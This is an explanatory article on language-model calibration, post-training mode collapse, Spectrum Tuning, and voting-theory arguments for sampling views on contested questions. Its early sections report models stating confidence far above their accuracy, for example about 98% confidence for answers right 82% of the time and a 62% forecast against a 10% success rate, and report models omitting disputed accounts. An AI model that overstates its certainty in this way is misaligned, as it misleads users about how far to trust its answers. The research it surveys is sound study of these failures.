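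Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. Doing worse than the guesser doesn't necessarily mean a model is poorly calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. The honest model in the example above does worse too, at 0.21. But a perfectly calibrated model can't average more than 0.25, so Flash-Lite's confidence was badly off.

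Newer models aren't all better calibrated. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence for almost every answer but was right about 82% of the time, whether the evidence was in plain view or buried. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was in plain view and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

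The gap was far larger on unsolved problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. On average, it stated a 62% chance of resolving each one, but it resolved nine, or about 10%. That is an impressive result, but a mathematician who used the stated chances to plan a year's work would have been badly misled. Forecasting success on a research problem also differs from being confident in a finished answer, so the size of this gap doesn't carry over to everyday questions.

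Averages like these don't show whether models are more confident when they are right. On one narrow task, guessing which answer a 17-year-old had written, the models mostly weren't. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 stated about 88% confidence almost every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong. For Claude Fable 5, the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12.

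A model's confidence also depends on the answer it has already given. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five small open models answers and had them write only the probability. The models barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and they favoured their own mistakes. Experiments on a small Qwen model in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) also suggest this dependence, since the parts that produce the confidence figure respond to the answer the model has committed to and hardly at all to whether it is true. This weakens a possible defence of sampling, that a model could draw answer B at random and then honestly add that B has only a 30% chance, because after writing B it may well report too high a figure.

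Kim and Kang also give a reason to distrust quick rankings of confidence measures. They compared the confidence a model states with the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. When they measured that probability after a different prompt but kept the answers the same, the other measure became the better calibrated one in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

### Doubt in words

Assistants often express doubt in phrases such as "I think" instead of percentages. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this wording matches the model's own consistency. A judge model rated how decisive each claim in a reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared this rating with the share of 20 further replies that supported the claim. Across 16 models and 10 datasets, the two matched poorly. Instructions that told models to reflect on their own certainty improved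 the match by up to 61%, while some existing methods for aligning confidence with accuracy made the match worse.

A model may use phrases like "perhaps" differently from people, but users could still learn what it means by them if, say, its "perhaps" always meant 90%. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models for such fixed meanings by averaging the consistency of all the claims that a model introduced with the same phrase. On new questions from the same dataset, this average was off by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets it was off by 0.12 to 0.29, and the averages for different phrases were close together. A user who has learned what a model's "probably" means in one subject therefore can't rely on it in another. A percentage may also be wrong, but its meaning is fixed, so someone can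 check it against results.

### Ambiguous questions and several correct answers

"Probably A, about 70%" is the right kind of reply when one answer is true and the model doesn't know which. It doesn't work when the doubt comes from an ambiguous question. Dhingra gives the example of who was president of the United States in 2025. Joe Biden was president until 20 January and Donald Trump was president afterwards, and a model can be certain of both facts. "Trump, about 95%" would be an odd reply because the figure is his share of the year, not the model's confidence. One sentence with both names and the date answers the question completely.

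Yona and colleagues therefore want models to identify why they are uncertain, so that a model can write "it depends on what you meant" when a question is ambiguous and "I don't recall" when it lacks the answer.

If A and B are both correct, as when a question asks for one of the two factions in the English Civil War, sampling between them is right every time, and so is always answering A. But how often each answer appears no longer measures confidence, so a program has to check whether the answers are compatible before counting them as disagreement.

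### Facts on which sources disagree

Authorities disagree about the answers to some factual questions. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (2026) describes how the volunteers who edit Wikidata, the open database maintained alongside Wikipedia, can mark a statement as disputed or as a hypothesis, as they do for the claim that Constantine of Preslav created the Cyrillic script.

In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu (2026) collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata and tested whether four models acknowledged the dispute. None did so reliably, and turning on reasoning mode hurt more than it helped. They argue that such questions can have several legitimate answers, depending on whose sources and authorities one recognises. A model that confidently asserts one value gives one side's answer without telling the user that it is disputed.

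A larger test found the same weakness even when models were told that sources might disagree. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, wrote 1,094 questions to which published sources give two different answers. They told 32 models to answer from memory, state every value they recalled and note where sources disagree. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts 52.4% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 45% of the time. The leading models almost always recalled at least one account, so their usual fault was leaving out the other.

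Reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 14 points here, unlike in Fane and Surdeanu's findings. The explicit instruction to report every value may explain some of the difference. Reasoning slightly lowered the scores of two of the smallest models. Without reasoning, one of them mentioned that some accounts put Marilyn Monroe's death on 4 August 1962 instead of 5 August, but with reasoning it stated that no reputable source gives a different date.

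The scores somewhat understate how useful the answers were, because not every disagreement deserves equal space. One question was how many members of New Zealand's parliament voted for a marriage bill at its first reading. Early reports gave 78, and the corrected count was 80. An answer of just "80" gets only partial credit, although most people who ask would need nothing more.

Sampling represents this kind of disagreement poorly. Each reader would get only one account, and how often a model gives each account may depend on how many web pages repeat it rather than on the strength of the evidence. Pan and colleagues found that models left out the second account more often when many more documents supported the first. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the share of complete replies by less than half a percentage point in the four models they tested.

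When sources disagree, a single reply can give both accounts and explain the difference. Mother Teresa's birth date is given as either 26 or 27 August 1910, and 18 of the 32 models mentioned both dates. Their replies typically explained that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th, the date she regarded as her true birthday. For the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic, 30 models gave both 50 million and 100 million as estimates.

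A confidence percentage has no clear meaning when the dispute is about whose authority counts, as with a contested border. In such cases, it is useful for the assistant to explain who recognises which border.

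## Why trained assistants vary too little

On factual questions, a narrow spread of answers usually helps users. But assistants also repeat themselves on requests that call for variety. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of its replies, and 85 of the 100 numbers never appeared. Researchers use the term mode collapse when a model's answers concentrate on one or a few outputs even though many others would be acceptable. Base models show it much less, so most explanations start from the difference between pretraining and post-training.

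### What next-word prediction preserves

In pretraining, the model's loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a question appears many times in the training text, followed by A in 60% of cases and by B in 40%. If the model gives A a probability of *p*, its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

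The average loss is lowest at *p* = 0.6, where it equals 0.673. It rises to 0.984 at *p* = 0.9 and 1.848 at *p* = 0.99, because the loss is large whenever B appears. A model that exaggerates the majority therefore has a higher loss, and pretraining pushes it back towards 60/40.

Sorensen and colleagues made this argument in 2024 with two qualifications. First, a model trained on the same text several times may memorise it instead of learning the proportions. Second, the words around a question can make some answers more likely. For example, cyclists and motorists would probably split differently over car-free streets, and a good predictor learns both splits. A base model's spread of answers then depends on the kind of web page the prompt resembles.

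### What training on rewards changes

In reward-based post-training, the model writes a response, a scoring system scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. When the aim is to please people, the scorer is usually a second model, called a reward model, trained to predict which of two responses human raters would prefer.

If the model answers A with probability *p* and B otherwise, its average reward is *p* times A's reward plus (1 − *p*) times B's. Suppose A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.99. A 60/40 split averages 0.996 and always answering A averages 1.00, so the model does best by never giving B, even though B is nearly as good. If the two score exactly the same, every split gives the same average reward, so nothing favours the original proportions over any others.

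Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. The goal is then to find the policy π (the model's probabilities for its responses) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward *r* for responses *y* to a prompt *x*. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model π_ref, such as the base model. It is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a known formula:

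$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. If responses A and B have equal rewards, a 60/40 split between them stays 60/40. But if A scores 0.3 more than B and β is 0.1, A's odds rise by a factor of *e*³, or about 20, and the split becomes 97/3. The penalty therefore preserves the original proportions only among responses that the scorer rates as equal.

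### Raters' taste for familiar text

People may seldom give equally good responses equal ratings. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters have a "typicality bias", a preference for text that sounds familiar. The paper draws on older findings in psychology, for example that people come to like things they have encountered before and tend to judge easily read text as more truthful.

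They measure how typical a response is by its log-probability under the base model, since the base model has learned what text usually looks like. The reward is then a sum of the response's real usefulness *u*, a bonus for typicality with weight α, and a noise term ε that depends only on the prompt:

$$r = u+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon$$

Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives a factor of exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β. The noise term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is

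$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{u/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}$$

The power γ equals 1 + α/β. If raters have any taste for the familiar, α is positive and γ is above 1. Among equally useful responses, the usefulness factor is the same for all, and the new probabilities are just the old ones raised to the power γ and rescaled. Take a base model that splits 60/40 between two equally good answers, and suppose α is twice β, so that γ is 3:

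$$\frac{0.6^3}{0.6^3+0.4^3}=\frac{0.216}{0.280}\approx 0.77$$

Raising probabilities to a power above 1, then rescaling them to sum to 1, has the same effect as lowering the temperature. A power of 3 corresponds to a temperature of one third. It turns a 60/40 split into about 77/23, and the residents' 50/30/20 split on car-free streets into roughly 78/17/5. A power of 10 would turn the 60/40 split into 98/2.

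Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and were rated equally correct. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the response that a base model assigned a higher probability. For each standard deviation of difference in typicality, the odds that the more typical response was rated more helpful rose by a factor of 1.42 or 1.47, depending on the base model. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65.

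These estimates can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they are based on the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. The odds are easier to interpret. A factor of 1.42 corresponds to a reward advantage of ln 1.42, or 0.35. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the more typical response by *e*^3.5, or about 33. Training can therefore turn a mild preference among raters into a very strong tendency in the model. The same applies to any other preference that raters share, such as one for long answers.

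However, two equally correct responses can still differ in quality. The more conventional one may also be clearer or better organised, and the raters may have been responding to that. There is good evidence of some bias towards typical text, but the size of that bias is less certain.

More data wouldn't remove the bias because, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out, a reward model that captured raters' preferences perfectly would also capture the bias.

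### The first measurements

The formulas describe an ideal result of training, so what happens to real models has to be measured. Sorensen and colleagues made some of the earliest measurements in 2024, comparing base models with their post-trained versions in the LLaMA, Llama 2, Gemma and GPT-3 families. They used multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and a 120-item personality questionnaire, and calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between each model's answers and people's.

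For Gemma 7B, a small Google model, the distance from US survey answers rose from 0.36 before post-training to 0.52 after. On the personality questionnaire, it rose from 0.29 to 0.56. The post-trained models also spread their probability over fewer options. Nearly every comparison showed the same pattern, although the base models were far from accurate. Japanese and US survey answers were only 0.26 apart, so even the base Gemma model's answers were further from US answers than Japanese answers were.

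The exception was GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about all their GPT-3 results, because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models and they couldn't confirm that the "before" model they tested was the base of the "after" model. The base version also had the worst score in the table, which left more room for improvement.

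### Tests with a known target

A model's answers may differ from survey results because it lacks information about what people think, or because it has that information but doesn't vary its answers accordingly. Jang and colleagues separated these two faults by stating the target distribution in the prompt, as in their 70/30 choice between A and B, so that the task didn't require knowledge of the world.

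GPT-4o treated instructions to give answers in set proportions as if they identified a single right answer. It always chose whichever letter was assigned 70%, even after the percentages were swapped. When told to give 1 half the time, 5 half the time and never 2, 3 or 4, it avoided the forbidden numbers but gave the same number in all 200 replies. When the prompt ruled out its favourite number, 42, it picked 37 in 52% of its replies. Five other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had their own favourites on the same task.

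To find out whether post-training was responsible, Jang and colleagues compared three small base models with their post-trained versions on five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, an even choice among five numbers, and two uneven choices among five. After post-training, the average total variation distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. Post-training clearly helped in one case, reducing Llama's distance on the 70/30 choice from 0.15 to 0.02. The base models weren't good samplers either, since all three failed both uneven five-way targets.

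The developers of OLMo-2, an open model, released a copy after every stage of training, so Jang and colleagues could follow the change step by step:

| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferred and rejected responses | 0.411 |
| After training on answers that a program can check | 0.442 |

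Typicality bias in preference data can explain only part of this rise. The distance had already increased by 0.085 before training used any pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It increased again in the last stage, where a program checks the answers without favoring familiar text. The simpler argument about rewards does explain the increase in the last stage, because a model gets the most reward by always giving the answer most likely to pass the check.

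It is harder to explain why the first stage, training on example answers, reduces variety. It typically uses the same loss as pretraining, so it should copy whatever spread the examples have. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that this kind of training does not inherently raise or lower diversity. Some models start out too varied for the task, and suitable examples can bring diversity closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low. Instruction datasets probably narrow a model because they tend to pair each prompt with one good answer. Zhang and colleagues mention other proposed causes, including overfitting to the examples and the rigid format of chat prompts.

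Two further experiments tie the collapse to instruction training. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same Qwen base model and received trillions more tokens of ordinary training, but its distance stayed low, at 0.168, so more training alone is not enough to cause the collapse. Jang and colleagues also took the difference in weights between the Qwen base model and its post-trained version and added fractions of it to the base model. The distance rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the difference added to 0.459 with all of it, and reached 0.519 at 125%, which goes beyond the released model.

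The OLMo-2 stages build on each other, so these results show when the distance grew, but not how much each method would increase it on its own. The models in these comparisons also have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Companies rarely release the base versions of their largest models, so outsiders can't run the same test on a leading assistant.

### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

Temperature is the obvious remedy, since the typicality account predicts an effect just like a low temperature. The trouble is the size of the correction. In the 70/30 test, GPT-4o's log-probabilities for A and B differed by 14.75 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which made A about 2.5 million times as likely as B. Temperature divides this gap. A 70/30 split needs a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847, so the required temperature is

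$$\tau=\frac{14.75}{0.847}\approx 17.4$$

A gap of exactly 14 nats would need a temperature of 16.5. The highest temperature OpenAI's interface allows is 2, which shrinks the gap from about 14.7 nats to about 7.4 and leaves B with about one chance in 1,600. A temperature of 17 would also make irrelevant words much more likely. Any word that was 2.5 million times less likely than A would rise to three sevenths of A's probability, just as B did, and a model's vocabulary contains many thousands of words.

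No single temperature would suit every question. For a target of 50/30/20, the gap between the top two answers was 3.75 nats, and a temperature of about 7 would bring those two into the right ratio. Asking for a specific split can also widen the gap. The gap between A and B was 6.5 nats when the prompt didn't mention percentages, and more than twice that when it asked for a 70/30 split.

### Sampling an answer and describing the spread

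Jang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by rewording the prompt. They tested eight prompts that asked GPT-4o for one answer at a time. Besides using the plain request, they tried methods such as telling the model how skewed its earlier answers had been, naming mode collapse and asking it to compensate, and showing it 20 answers in the right proportions. The average distance from the target was between 0.43 and 0.52 for all eight prompts.

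One prompt told the model to draw a random number between 0 and 1, then choose A if the number was below 0.7 and B otherwise. The model's supposedly random numbers averaged 0.46 and never went above 0.65, so it always chose A. The same procedure would work with a number from an ordinary random-number generator.

Two other prompts asked for the whole distribution in one reply, either as a list of 20 answers or as a set of probabilities that an outside program then sampled from. Both had an average distance of 0.03. A list is easier because the model can balance each new item against those it has already written. In a test on real survey questions, where the prompt didn't include the answer, describing the distribution also came closer to people's answers than sampling did. Zhang and colleagues use a similar request to get more varied writing.

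### How much useful variety disappears

Some of the lost variety may not be worth keeping. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that post-training mainly removes poor content and gathers the rest into longer answers. As a result, they say, the model gives several views in each response instead of different views in different responses.

Their example is the question of which medicine to take for a cold. One response from the base model recommended common painkillers, and another advised a hot bath, fluids and rest. A third warned against unnecessary antibiotics, and a fourth was a fragment of computer data listing drugs and doses. The post-trained model wrote one long answer that covered painkillers, fluids, rest and antibiotics. Its responses resemble each other more, but a user who asks once gets more of the useful advice and no stray data.

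Lake and colleagues support this with two measurements. First, they checked which pieces of information in the base model's responses also appeared after post-training. Most of the missing pieces were unhelpful, and most of the helpful ones remained. Second, they had GPT-4 label the stance of each response to questions with conflicting answers, and found that post-trained models covered both sides more often. GPT-4 also judged which information was helpful. This may bias the first result, since GPT-4 is itself a post-trained assistant and could rate content as helpful partly because it sounds like an assistant's.

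The explanation suits long answers to open questions. It can't explain why models choose 42 as a random number, because a single number can't combine several answers, and 58 is no worse a choice. It doesn't explain the survey results either, because a model that must pick one option can't cover the others, and an option that many people choose isn't poor content. It also doesn't explain the OLMo-2 results, where all the targets were choices between letters or numbers.

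Even long answers fall far short of including every viewpoint. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* tested eight models on 60 questions, using the views of 1,208 people chosen to represent the US population. On a scale where 1.0 means that a reply covers every viewpoint, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. These scores compare replies with people's views, not with replies from base models, and a single reply from a base model might well cover fewer viewpoints.

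Comparing base models with assistants is fairer if only valid responses count. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) did this with 22 tasks that have many valid answers and a program to check them. They drew 100 outputs per task from models in three families and counted the different valid ones. With only a description of the task, base models averaged 5.8 and instruction-tuned models 11.7. Most of the base models' variety was invalid, as Lake and colleagues would expect. But when the prompt also included three examples, the base models rose to 44.2 and the instruction-tuned ones only to 20.7. Once the task is clear, base models produce about twice as many different valid answers, so post-training suppresses valid variety as well as invalid answers.

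### Spectrum Tuning

Jang and colleagues suggest, but don't test, several changes to training, such as scoring groups of responses together so that repeating one answer no longer gets the highest score. Spectrum Tuning, a related method that has been tested, trains a base model to match distributions of answers directly instead of training it on single good responses, as is usual.

The training data come from a collection of more than 90 tasks drawn from over 40 sources. Many tasks record how individual people answered surveys, rated texts or chose between chatbot replies. Others consist of interchangeable texts, such as poems in a given form, or of random draws from a known distribution. Every task has the same format: a description, an optional input such as a survey question, and an output. Training then repeats these steps:

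1. The program picks a task and takes a set of examples from it, such as one person's answers to a series of questions.
2. It shuffles the examples, because their order shouldn't matter.
3. It puts the task description in front of them, except in a random 20% of cases, where it leaves the description out.
4. The model predicts the whole sequence, but the program calculates the loss only on the outputs. It ignores the description and the inputs. If the description is missing, it ignores the first output too, since the model had no way of knowing what the task was.
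5. The program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss and moves on to another task. It goes through the data only once, which limits memorising.

When the model predicts the first output, its context contains only the description and perhaps a question. These don't determine which answer this particular person gave, so the model predicts best by spreading its probability over all the valid answers in their usual proportions. The 60/40 argument from pretraining applies here too, but now it is clear whose answers count. By the tenth output, the context includes nine of the person's answers, and the model predicts best by shifting its probabilities to fit them.

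Sorensen and colleagues call this second ability in-context steerability and found that ordinary post-training weakens it. Across 76 comparisons on tasks that require it, instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 and more accurate in only 7. But on general knowledge and reasoning tasks, the instruction-tuned models were at least as accurate in nearly every case. This is consistent with the result from Jang and colleagues, who showed GPT-4o 20 examples without success. An assistant can use examples to work out what the task is, but it is bad at using them to change how often it gives each answer.

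Spectrum tuning was tested on Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, using tasks from sources that the training data didn't include. On multiple-choice tasks, the Spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in only 3 comparisons, got worse in 2 and showed no significant difference in 10.

When predicting how an individual answered the World Values Survey, three versions of Gemma were about equally accurate: the base model was correct 42.1% of the time, the instruction-tuned one 40.4% and the Spectrum-tuned one 42.6%. But the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy was 0.015 for the base model, 0.223 for the instruction-tuned one and 0.006 for the Spectrum-tuned one. The instruction-tuned model was far more certain of its guesses than the others. Spectrum Tuning gave the best calibration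 in 9 of the 15 comparisons. Its clearest failure was on a set of opinion statements, where it made Gemma's calibration worse.

The Spectrum-tuned models also came closer to the target populations. Sorensen and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with the real distribution on seven datasets it hadn't trained on, including international opinion surveys. Spectrum Tuning beat the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, matched it in 10 and did worse in one. The comparison counted only valid answers, so these figures leave out another weakness of the base models. They put only half of their probability on valid answers, compared with over 90% for the Spectrum-tuned models.

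On the 22 tasks with checkable answers, Spectrum tuning helped most when the prompt had no examples. The Spectrum-tuned models then produced 36.7 different valid outputs per 100, about three times as many as the instruction-tuned models. With three examples and a description, they produced 49.2, only slightly more than the base models.

Much of the improvement came from training on tasks whose answers vary. When Sorensen and colleagues instead trained on tasks with one right answer, in the same format, the resulting models matched target populations worse than the base models did. Training that started from instruction-tuned models matched populations as well as training that started from base models, and produced nearly as much variety. Ordinary post-training therefore doesn't seem to erase the information about how answers are distributed, since a fairly short round of new training brings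 it back.

Spectrum tuning has not produced a better general assistant. Spectrum-tuned models perform about as well as base models on standard tests of ability, and generally worse than instruction-tuned ones. Human judges rated the Gemma versions' replies to 200 open-ended chat prompts. On half of the prompts, the Spectrum-tuned version gave more distinct, usable replies than the base or instruction-tuned version. On the other half, it did no better than the base model, and it often ignored instructions such as "In five words". All three models were small, and the training required a few special format tokens from the instruction-tuned versions.

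Sorensen and colleagues hope that further work can combine the strengths of both kinds of model. But they also say that giving the single best reply and matching a spread of replies may conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each and have to choose between them for each use.

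## Arguments for and against sampling a view on contested questions

Spectrum Tuning suggests that developers could train an assistant to answer contested questions in the proportions that a population does. That doesn't settle whether they should. Suppose 60% of a city's residents support closing its centre to cars and 40% oppose it. The two sides agree on the facts but weigh clean air, trade and easy access differently. A thousand residents, 600 in favour and 400 against, each ask an assistant whether the city should do it.

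### One question under four designs

| Design | What one user sees | What the 1,000 users receive |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the majority view | A case for yes | 1,000 cases for yes |
| Sample one view per conversation | A case for yes or a case for no, never both | About 600 cases for yes and 400 for no |
| Give all reasonable views | Both cases | Both cases, 1,000 times |
| Decline to take a side | A refusal with no arguments | No arguments for either answer |

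Chance would shift the sampled total a little, usually to somewhere between 570 and 630 cases for yes.

An assistant that samples its answer agrees with fewer users than one that always gives the majority view. With 600 supporters and 400 opponents, an assistant that always says yes agrees with 600 people. One that says yes 60% of the time agrees with about 360 supporters and 160 opponents, or 520 people in all. The appeal of sampling is that opponents sometimes hear their own side.

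An undecided resident learns nothing when the assistant declines to answer. The developer also still has to decide which questions are too contested to answer.

### The case for sampling

An assistant that talks to everyone could shift public opinion. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, cites an experiment in which conversations with chatbots moved voting intentions by up to two percentage points. Suppose a city of 1,000 residents is split 60/40 in favor of a proposal, and one in twenty residents who read a case against their own view change their minds. If the assistant always argues for yes, 20 of the 400 opponents switch, and the split becomes 62/38. If everyone asks again, another 19 switch. If this happens often enough, hardly any opponents remain, even though nobody has produced a new argument.

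With sampling, 40% of the 600 supporters read a case for no, which is 240 people. Of the 400 opponents, 60% read a case for yes, which is also 240 people. Twelve people switch in each direction, so the split stays at 60/40. The same is true of any split, because if a share *p* of people say yes, the people who read the opposing case on each side make up *p*(1 − *p*) of the whole group.

Sampling still allows overall opinion to change. If the case for yes is better and persuades one reader in ten, 24 people switch to yes and 12 to no. That matters because Stray warns against training an assistant to have no effect on people's opinions. Such an assistant would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, to stop users from changing their minds.

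A reply that presents both cases may do slightly worse by this measure. If one in twenty people on each side switched after reading it, 30 supporters would move to no and 20 opponents to yes, leaving 590 to 410. Giving both sides equal space when one has more supporters would then move opinion towards an even split. The equal switching rate is only an assumption, though, and people who change their minds after reading both cases arguably have better reasons than those who do so after reading only one.

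Sampling also avoids sudden reversals. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a rule that always follows the majority flips completely when a near-tie tips the other way. If support for closing the centre fell from 51% to 49%, an assistant following that rule would change all 1,000 replies, while one that samples would change about 20. The shift might not be real, since a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

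Another argument is about fairness to minorities. *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* (Saunders, 2010) defends lottery voting, in which everyone votes and one randomly chosen vote decides the outcome. Each voter has the same chance of being decisive, so a group with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning. Saunders thinks this is most attractive where the same minority would otherwise lose every time, where the dispute is over interests or values, and where no option is terrible. If the sides change from issue to issue, most people win more often than they lose under majority rule, and a lottery would usually satisfy fewer people.

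Finally, some formats allow only one short answer. Sorensen and colleagues noted in 2024 that Overton pluralism needs long replies, and that short answers may call for another form of pluralism. The case for sampling is very good in one such format, the preference label. Developers often use a model in place of human raters to mark the better of two responses, and each label must name one response or a tie. If raters would split 60/40 on a matter of taste, a model that always picks the majority's choice makes the labels look unanimous. Sampled labels keep the disagreement in the data, and no individual relies on any single label for advice.

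### What random dictatorship adds

Lottery voting has an older, harsher name, random dictatorship. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) describes putting all the ballots in a hat, drawing one, and choosing the option it ranks first. An assistant that samples residents' views does the same thing, with a new draw for every conversation.

Deciding by one randomly drawn ballot gives voters no reason to lie about their first choice. Suppose 40% of residents want to close the centre, 35% want to leave it open, and 25% want to close it only at weekends, with leaving it open as their second choice. If the option with the most votes wins, the weekend group does better by voting to leave the centre open, which then beats full closure by 60% to 40%. If one ballot decides, a weekend supporter gains nothing by doing this, because their ballot matters only if it is drawn,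 and then they get their second choice instead of their first.

Gibbard proved that very few methods have this property. If there are at least three options, and the method never picks an option that everyone ranks below another, it must choose a voter at random and adopt that voter's top choice, though some voters may be more likely to be chosen than others. If all voters must also count equally, the only such method is the draw from the hat.

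The theorem is weaker support for sampling than it may seem. With only two options, majority voting also gives nobody a reason to lie, so the theorem offers no reason to prefer a lottery for the 60/40 question. Gibbard also meant the result as bad news. He called the draw from the hat "unattractive" and thought all such schemes "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions.

Drawing a ballot at random can miss a compromise that everybody would prefer to the draw. Suppose each resident values their first choice at 1 and the opposite at 0, and everyone values weekend closure at 0.8. The draw is worth 0.6 on average to supporters of full closure and 0.4 to opponents. Both groups would do better with weekend closure, but it can never win because nobody ranks it first. Gibbard shows that the only method that always avoids this kind of loss and gives nobody a reason to lie is a dictatorship,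 in which the same person always decides.

The parallel also fails for a more basic reason. A city can't both close its centre to cars and leave it open, so somebody has to lose, and a lottery can be a fair way to decide who. But a reply can include both views by adding a paragraph. Saunders defends proportional chances as a substitute when people can't have proportional results, and that substitute is seldom needed in a conversation.

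### Proportional and lottery-based alignment

Recent alignment research borrows several of these voting rules, which give different results in the 60/40 case. Kim and colleagues want the probability of each answer to follow the share of people who rank it first. For two answers, their method gives exactly 60% and 40%. With more answers, it is harder to apply because developers usually collect comparisons between pairs of responses instead of full rankings.

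For example, suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. People split 50/50 on every pair, as they would in a second population where all six possible rankings are equally common. B is nobody's first choice in the first population but is the first choice of a third of people in the second, even though the pairwise comparisons are identical. A method that uses only pairwise comparisons therefore cannot reproduce random dictatorship.

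Kim and colleagues address this by using an upper limit. The share of people whose first choice is a given answer can't exceed the share who prefer that answer in its worst comparison, so they give each answer a probability in proportion to that limit. Here every limit is 50%, so each answer gets a probability of one third. That is right for the evenly mixed population but too high for B in the other.

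A test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard training on human preferences produced recommendations that beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons, but it gave some people's favourite film no chance of being recommended. The proportional method won only 60% of comparisons, but even the worst-served film got 49% of its proportional share. In another test, with a small language model and invented preferences among ten colours, the proportional method gave the worst-served colour only 9% of its share, compared with zero under a standard method.

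*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) recommends a different rule, *maximal lotteries*, for training language models. If a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, that answer gets a probability of one, so the rule would always answer yes to the 60/40 question. Chance plays a part when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the lottery then spreads its probability over the competing answers, so the training target reflects the unresolved disagreement.

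Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can always pick a majority winner and also guarantee every group's first choice even a small fraction of its proportional share, so developers have to choose between these aims.

Random dictatorship appears in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026). The paper assumes that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of features of the responses. Under that assumption, a single model whose answers vary at random can give everyone the same average benefit as a random draw among separate models for each person, either exactly or as closely as developers like. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe this randomness as a form of compromise between people who disagree. Gibbard's theorem also has less force under this assumption, because other rules, including a separate majority vote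 on each question, become immune to lying.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that standard preference training can already amount to sampling a rater for each question, whereas Kim and colleagues say that it always picks the majority's answer. The two papers make different assumptions about the finished model. If the model chooses between two answers with the probabilities it has learned from raters, it gives an answer that 60% of raters prefer 60% of the time. If further training pushes the model to get the highest reward, it always gives that answer. Real assistants give a narrow range of answers, which looks more like the second case.

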